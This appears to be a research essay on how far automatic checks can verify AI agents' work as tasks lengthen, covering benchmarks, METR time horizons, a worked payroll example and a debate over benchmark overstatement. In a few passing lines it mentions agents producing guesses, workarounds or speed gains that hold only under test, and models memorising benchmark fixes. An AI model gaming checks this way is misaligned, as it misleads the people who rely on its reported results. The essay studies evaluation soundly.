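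An agent's reproduction of a published paper can be checked against the paper's own numbers. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), astrophysicists set a tolerance for each number from their papers, and an agent gets credit for a task only if all its values are within tolerance. Experts also read agents' runs to look for guesses and workarounds. In *PaperBench* (2025), an AI judge grades each submission against a rubric for about $66. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), an AI judge with a separate rubric for each task matched human rankings better than one with general instructions, but it still disagreed with people on several tasks.

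Forecasts are easy to score once the event has happened, provided the question was properly specified in advance. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) specifies the event, the source that will settle it and the date, then applies a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score for stating their true beliefs. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while 50% gives 0.25 and 100% gives 0.30. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes how to avoid waiting years for results by asking a model about events that happened after its training data ends. This works only if the model can't look up the answer.

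A lawyer can check a draft contract against a term sheet, which lists what the parties have agreed. The open model in *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) scored 0.829 out of 1 when graded this way, but when it reviewed contract clauses, it raised only 24% of the points in the official commentary. The two tests differ in several ways, but checking against a term sheet can't catch a risk that the term sheet leaves out. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, graded 8,956 clauses written by four small models, rating each clause by its worst defect. About 59% needed legal review or redrafting. A typical failure was a limit on liability with no exception for fraud. AI models did the grading, and people reviewed about a tenth of it.

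Tools can test web pages against accessibility and performance standards, as *Design Theater* (2026) describes, but a page that meets those standards isn't necessarily pleasant or clear. In *PerceptUI* (2026), AI judges that saw only screenshots often disagreed with people about which of two pages was better, partly because a screenshot doesn't show what happens when someone clicks. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) found that judgments also varied among 17 people with design experience. A company with enough visitors can instead run an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user to one of two versions and compares what the two groups do.

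### Fourteen tasks compared

In this table, the running cost includes any waiting.

| Task | Available check | Building cost | Running cost | What slips through | Who must still read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical proof | Proof checker | Moderate: formal statement and definitions | Low | A valid proof of the wrong theorem | Mathematician: statement and definitions |
| Code change | Project's tests | Low if tests exist | Very low | Untidy code, untested cases | Maintainer: the change |
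| Chip design | Simulation and formal tools | Very high | High | Unlisted cases, wrong assumptions | Engineers: test plan and assumptions |
| Software from a specification | Tests of each requirement | Moderate | Low | Missing or wrong requirements | Client: specification and prototype |
| Machine learning research | Score on unseen data | Moderate | Low to very high | Leaks, luck, weak baselines | Researcher: winning code and search record |
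| Running a business | Profit | Very low | Months, possible losses | Luck, harm to others | Owner: messages and accounts |
| Report or analysis | Rubric, source checks | High for one report | Low | Omissions, unwise advice | Expert: the report |
| Research direction | Later results | Low | Years | Neglected good ideas | Several experts: the proposal |
| Speeding up a program | Old outputs and a timer | Low | Low | Changed behaviour, gains only under test | Engineer: the code |
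| Moving a database | Matching queries | Moderate | Low | Data missing from the design, platform faults | Engineer: design and discrepancies |
| Reproducing a paper | Published numbers or a rubric | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Guesses, workarounds | Specialist: code and run record |
| Making forecasts | Scoring rule | Low | Days to years | Lucky guesses, unimportant questions | Forecaster: question wording |
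| Drafting a contract | Term-sheet checklist | Low to moderate | Low | Missing exceptions, unenforceable clauses | Lawyer: the contract |
| Designing an interface | Standards tools, A/B tests | Low to moderate | Seconds to weeks | Confusing steps, rare users' problems | Designer and users: the working interface |

A check that runs quickly can still leave a lot to read. Tests can run on a code change in seconds, but the maintainer may still have to read the whole change. By contrast, a mathematician may have only a page to read after a computer spends hours checking a proof.

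### Tasks that change place

The report on Brazil can become partly checkable if its author makes definite predictions. "At least 5,000 customers by the end of 2028" can be checked against the company's accounts, while "demand looks promising" is too vague to score. A client could ask for 20 definite predictions, some due within weeks. If they come true, the author probably understood the market, but that won't show whether Brazil was a better choice than Mexico.

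Skill at forecasting clearly defined events may not carry over to vague ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection that AI models would match the best human forecasters around late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The paper leaves open whether this skill would extend to distant events that people can't define clearly enough to agree on whether they have happened.

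A reproduction task can look uncheckable simply because agents are bad at it. If every attempt leaves out the difficult parts, a grader has almost nothing to compare. Suppose a reproduction has 20 requirements and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each. If that chance is 50%, the agent meets all 20 about once in a million attempts. At 80% it succeeds about 1% of the time, and at 95% about 36%. A pass-or-fail check would show almost no progress between 50% and 80%, although the average number of requirements met rises from 10 to 16.

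Tasks can also become harder to check. SWE-bench Verified lost much of its value once models had memorised some of the fixes.

### A 200-hour payroll system

Suppose a retailer with staff in Britain and Australia asks an agent to replace its payroll system. The work would take skilled people 200 hours: 60 for tax calculations, 40 for transferring data, 50 for interpreting employment rules and 50 for the interface.

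Tests can check most of the tax calculations. HMRC's *Software developers* (2026) provides official British test data for income tax, National Insurance and student loans. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) counts an American tax return as correct only if every evaluated line matches the expected value. An accountant still has to confirm that the test cases cover the company's arrangements, such as bonuses and pension contributions.

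Someone has to make the rules explicit before anyone can build the check. Maclean, Cakmak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic and Syntactic Understanding in Large Language Models for Payroll Systems*, gave models pay data for 100 invented employees and compared the results with a hidden spreadsheet containing the formulas. On one complex payroll, GPT-5 calculated net pay to within five cents for 85% of employees when it had to work out the rules from the column names, and for 100% when it was given the formulas. With partial explanations, its score fell to 66%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored zero even with the formulas. Newer models would probably do better, but the spreadsheet could catch these errors only because someone had already decided on the formulas.

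Engineers can check the data transfer by running matching queries on both systems, then calculating the same month's pay on each and comparing every payslip. A person has to decide which old records to keep and investigate the differences, some of which may come from faults in the old system.

A lawyer needs to check the employment rules. Australian awards set minimum pay and conditions for particular kinds of work, and many employers paid a fixed salary that they expected to cover everything an award required over a year. In September 2025 the Federal Court ruled that a salary payment counts only towards what the employee is owed for that pay period, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Federal Court provides guidance on annual salaries* (2025) explains. Suppose a manager receives $2,000 a fortnight, and the award entitles her to $2,300 for a busy fortnight and $1,700 for the next. Her pay matches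 the award over the four weeks, so software using the old interpretation would calculate that she is owed nothing more, but under the ruling the company owes her $300 for the busy fortnight.

Tests written from the old interpretation would pass the wrong software. The payslip comparison would flag the correct software as faulty, because its results would differ from the old system's. The question needed a lawyer in early 2025, but now that the court has settled it, an engineer can turn the manager's case into a test without asking a lawyer every time. The mistake can be very expensive. SBS's *Woolworths and Coles say underpayment court decision could cost them $1 billion* reports that Woolworths alone estimated a liability of up to 750 million Australian dollars before tax.

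Software can check a payroll interface for unlabelled buttons, poor contrast and slow pages, but a designer has to watch clerks use it to find out whether they can correct a late timesheet without paying someone twice.

If reviewing the whole system took a quarter as long as building it, roughly the ratio in GDPval, it would take 50 hours. With the tests in place, an accountant might need 2 hours, an engineer 4, a lawyer 12, and the designer and clerks 10 together. By these guesses, the total would fall to 28 hours, 22 of them spent on the employment rules and the interface.

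Splitting the work this way can hide problems between the parts. If the engineers transfer only yearly totals of hours worked, every transferred value can match the old system, but the company still can't work out what it owes for each fortnight. Woolworths based its own estimate on records of when its staff had clocked in and out.

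## How the checkable share changes as tasks get longer

Automatic checks can verify about half of the 200 hours of work on the retailer's payroll system, but judging the whole task still requires reading the rest. A benchmark that included only the tax calculations could be checked entirely automatically.

The "checkable share" of long work can therefore mean several things:

- The whole-task share is the share of tasks that an outcome check settles completely, so that nobody has to read the work.
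- The hours share is the share of working hours that go into parts an outcome check can settle, counting the hours a skilled person would need without AI.
- The benchmark share is the share of a benchmark's tasks that have automatic grading.

### Five parts or twenty

Suppose a task consists of equally long parts, and each part independently has a 90% chance of having a check that settles whether it was done correctly. The whole task can be checked this way only if every part has such a check, so the share of n-part tasks that can be fully checked is 0.9ⁿ, or 59% for five parts and 12% for twenty. In both cases, the parts with checks make up 90% of the hours of work on average.

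In practice, parts of the same project tend to be similarly checkable. If one part of a compression program has good tests, the next part probably does too, while most parts of a marketing strategy have to be read. Suppose each part has a 99% chance of being checkable in half of all projects and an 81% chance in the other half. The average is still 90%, but 42% of 20-part projects can now be checked throughout, nearly all of them from the more checkable half. If every project were either checkable throughout or not at all, length would not affect the checkable share.

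| Parts | Whole-task share: independent parts | Whole-task share: 99% and 81% projects | Whole-task share: perfect correlation | Hours share in all three cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 42% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 18% | 90% | 90% |

Other patterns lower the share of whole tasks that can be checked. Suppose every project has ten parts, and in exactly one of them somebody decides what the result is for, a decision no check can settle. Then 90% of the parts can be checked, but none of the projects can be checked as a whole. A lot of commercial work is probably closer to this pattern than to any column of the table.

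The parts of a long task can also interact. METR uses "long task" to mean a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split up, so it counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. In a long task, every part can pass its own check while the whole fails, as the payroll system would if the engineers transferred only yearly totals.

On the other hand, a check on the finished product can make checks on the parts unnecessary. A mathematician makes many doubtful choices on the way to a proof, and Lean doesn't need to judge any of them. If a share e of tasks have a check like this, the whole-task share is

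e + (1 − e) × 0.9ⁿ

With e at 30%, the checkable share is 39% for tasks with 20 parts and 30% for tasks with 100. For very long tasks, the share depends almost entirely on e, so it matters a great deal whether longer tasks are more or less likely to have a check that covers the whole task.

### Why the share might fall

Longer tasks usually include more kinds of work. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, divides AI research into six phases, using a list from Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Fixing a bug falls almost entirely under "build", and tests may be enough to check it. A six-month project goes through all six phases, and no test can show whether the researchers chose the right question.

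This reduces the whole-task share, but the hours share falls only if such decisions take up a growing fraction of the time. If researchers spend 5% of their hours deciding what to do, whether the project lasts a week or a year, the hours share needn't change.

OpenAI's researchers still do most of the high-level planning themselves. Planning made up a very small fraction of what their agents wrote, although agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. Researchers may keep the planning because agents are bad at it or because it's hard to tell whether an agent's plan is good, and the data don't show which.

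People also had to help more as tasks became more complex. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. So someone was following the work closely enough to intervene, even when the outcome was clear in the end.

Longer projects also often aim at results that take longer to appear.

Work may also seem to become less checkable even if the checkable share of hours stays the same. If agents take over most of the checkable parts, people will spend more of their remaining time on the rest, just as requirements errors make up more of the errors left after good testing. OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of its researchers' effort.

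### Why it might rise

A long task is more likely to end in a complete product. Half a compiler may do nothing that can be usefully tested, but a finished one can translate thousands of real programs. The agent that rebuilt gotree must have made many design decisions, but a customer who cares only about the output doesn't need to judge each one.

Building a check also makes more sense when reading takes longer. In the example from the start, a check that took 30 hours to build replaced 4-hour readings and saved time from the eighth attempt on. If a task is 20 times as long, reading it takes 80 hours. If the check then takes three times as long to build, or 90 hours, it saves time from the second attempt on. Building time probably does grow more slowly than reading time for a program with many similar functions, but not for a contract whose clauses each raise a different legal problem.

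A long project also uses the same check many times. An agent that makes 500 changes to a program can run the tests after each one, which spreads the work of writing them over 500 uses, even if the customer wants the program only once.

AI can also reduce the time people spend building checks. If an agent writes the 30-hour check and a person reviews it in 3 hours, the check takes less of that person's time than reading even one attempt. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that the time savings can be very large in mathematics. But the reviewer still has to notice any misunderstanding the agent built into its tests.

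When checking takes less work, the share of whole tasks that can be checked by outcome can rise at every length, even if long tasks remain less checkable than short ones. Suppose that in one year the share rises from 50% to 60% for day-long tasks and from 20% to 30% for month-long tasks. If agents move from day-long to month-long tasks in the same year, the checkable share of what they do falls from 50% to 30%. People who say the share is rising and people who say it is falling could then both cite accurate figures.

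### What benchmarks leave out

Benchmark results can't easily settle the disagreement, because benchmark builders have strong reasons to leave out tasks that are hard to grade. A benchmark is useful only if many models can attempt the same tasks, and someone has to grade every attempt.

One rule of thumb is that grading a task, over its whole lifetime, should cost no more than having a person do the task once. If each grade takes 5% of the task's length, that allows 20 grades. METR runs every model on every task six times, so 20 grades would cover three models. For a 40-hour task, each grade would take two hours. Fithian analysed results for 26 models, and grading six runs of such a task for each model would take 312 hours.

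Even 5% is too low for some kinds of work. In GDPval, reviewing took about 27% as long as doing the task, which would bring the total to nearly 1,700 hours. An automatic grader could do the same job using only computing time.

Timing people on long tasks is expensive too. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Faisal reports that METR therefore relies on estimates for most of the human times in its latest collection.

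METR chose the tasks in its earlier collection to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer could evaluate, so nearly all of them, short or long, could be checked by outcome. Few of the tasks were long. In January 2026, METR increased the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, out of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). As of March, none was longer than 30 hours, according to a METR note (2026) whose author considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in the results.

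Other benchmarks have a similar bias. In 2026, Zora Wang and colleagues matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents to occupations in the US labour market and found that they concentrate on programming, although most people work in other fields. This is only indirect evidence about checkability, because some programming isn't easy to test, though much of it is, and some other work, such as bookkeeping, is fairly easy to check.

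Leaving uncheckable tasks out of a benchmark can make agents look better, and the effect can grow with task length. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of checkable tasks and 20% of the rest, whatever the length, and that 80% of hour-long tasks are checkable but only 20% of week-long ones. A benchmark of only checkable tasks would show 60% success at both lengths, while agents would succeed at 52% of all hour-long tasks and 28% of all week-long ones. The gap would grow from 8 points to 32 only because a smaller share of the long tasks is checkable.

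### Time horizons of more than a day

METR's November 2026 update shows very fast progress on tasks with checkable answers. According to Kinniment and colleagues, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth per year. Faisal describes the current level as about a working week, though a working week is longer than 27 hours.

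The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. METR usually bases a task's length on the times of the people who finished it, and counting failed human attempts as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

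Length also predicts difficulty only loosely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain most of the difference between these tasks.

Messiness is part of the explanation. In its original 2025 paper, METR rated tasks for messiness on 16 factors, such as whether an agent could make an irreversible mistake or use up a limited resource. Agents did worse on messier tasks. But a messy task can still be checked by its outcome. For example, an agent that wastes its budget will have less money in the bank.

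Agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic scoring, so the automatic scores left out some of what METR wanted from the work. METR has too few judgement tasks to show whether they leave out more as tasks get longer.

### Tasks that researchers hand over

Companies can avoid much of this selection by looking at the work their own staff give to agents. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents do such work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model to answer users.

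Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used these data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam also used figures that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Faisal reports that Naam's task horizon for an 80% success rate was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam then estimated that METR's method would give the same models horizons 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six hours for Google's models and nine for OpenAI's.

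Naam also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

Some of the criticism concerns how Naam estimated the benchmark horizons. He didn't have METR measurements for these models, so he derived horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For the most advanced model available on 1 September, the same method gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one. This is close to the 27 hours in METR's November update, but the 26.7-hour figure is an estimate, not a METR measurement. METR had also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier tasks. If the benchmark horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, the ratio for OpenAI could be from 14 to 76. The exact ratio is therefore very uncertain, but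 this kind of error alone can't account for the whole gap.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that METR and OpenAI may base their task times on people with different levels of familiarity with the code. METR times people who are new to a project, and its original paper found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix some issues as the developers who maintained the code. If OpenAI's times refer to researchers who know their own code, a task that METR would time at an hour and a half could count as 10 or 15 minutes at OpenAI. A fivefold difference would reduce the ratio from 33 to about 7.

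Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR can choose tasks that people have completed, but researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do, such as making a hopeless idea work. Suppose an agent's success falls with task length along the kind of curve METR fits, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and on the same curve it does that only on tasks of 24 minutes or less. Its 80% horizon is then a fifth as long, though its ability hasn't changed. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any length.

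A fivefold effect from familiarity and a fivefold effect from impossible requests would together explain most of a 33-fold gap. These figures only illustrate that ordinary differences between two sets of tasks can produce a ratio of this size. Naam's adjustment to the OpenAI figure may already account for some of these differences.

Ratios also need care because Fithian found that, on METR's tasks, the difficulty for AI hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, although it rises steadily outside that range. A small drop in ability can therefore shorten a horizon from 30 minutes to nine, and both of Naam's internal horizons are in that range. If researchers' tasks follow the same pattern, the gap in ability is much smaller than a 33-fold gap in time makes it seem.

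The slow growth is hard to interpret too, because researchers change what they ask for. OpenAI reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If a researcher gives a better agent harder two-hour tasks, its success rate on them may stay the same even though the agent has improved. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may do better inside the company.

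Naam is still right about the main practical point, that people shouldn't expect a model with a 27-hour horizon to do three days of ordinary work well half the time. METR gives much the same warning.

### Why a low success rate doesn't measure checkability

These data don't show that most real work is hard to check, because agents can also fail at work that is easy to check. For example, engineers can often check new inference code against the old version, yet agents failed at most of OpenAI's complex tasks of this kind. Agents can also be good at work that is hard to check, such as explaining an unfamiliar paper to someone who hasn't read it.

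The overall success rate mixes together at least three unknowns. Let c be the checkable share of the tasks, and suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of checkable tasks and 30% of the others. If it succeeds at 46% overall, then

0.60c + 0.30(1 − c) = 0.46

so c is about 53%. With success rates of 50% and 40% instead, c would be 60%. If the agent did equally well on both kinds of task, c could be anything at all.

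OpenAI's method weakens the inference further. In its September data, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a reliable outcome. If the November figures follow the same rule, the 46% excludes tasks with no clear outcome, and the remaining failures mostly need some other explanation, such as missing context or a hard bug. But a task with a clear outcome wasn't necessarily checked by its outcome, since the classifier may have based its judgment on a complaint from a researcher who had read the work.

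### Measuring the share itself

None of this evidence directly measures the whole-task share or the hours share, but it supports the guess that, across ordinary work, the whole-task share very likely falls as tasks get longer. This is because a single decision that needs a reader makes the whole task count as uncheckable. The main exceptions are projects with a check on the finished product, such as formal proofs and copies of existing programs. The hours share could rise or fall, and might hardly change.

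OpenAI may already have the data to publish the share of tasks with uncertain outcomes at each length. If that share rose steeply from one-hour to eight-hour tasks, it would suggest that long tasks are harder to check. The classifier might also label outcomes uncertain for other reasons, such as a researcher abandoning a task or finishing it elsewhere, so someone would have to read a sample of the uncertain cases.

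A direct measurement would start with a random sample of tasks that people do, including those they would never give to an agent. Before the work began, experts would divide each task into parts, estimate the hours for each, and write down any outcome check they would accept as final. If they chose the checks afterwards, they might call a task checkable because they had seen which test the work passed. Other experts would then read the finished work that passed to find out how often the checks were sufficient.

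Researchers would need nearly 100 tasks of each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the whole-task share from 60% to 40%. If the longer tasks took 40 hours and reading took a quarter as long, reading 100 of them would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one expert. The total would be lower if some of the work failed, since only work that passed would need such a reading. Researchers would also have to pay for the tasks themselves.
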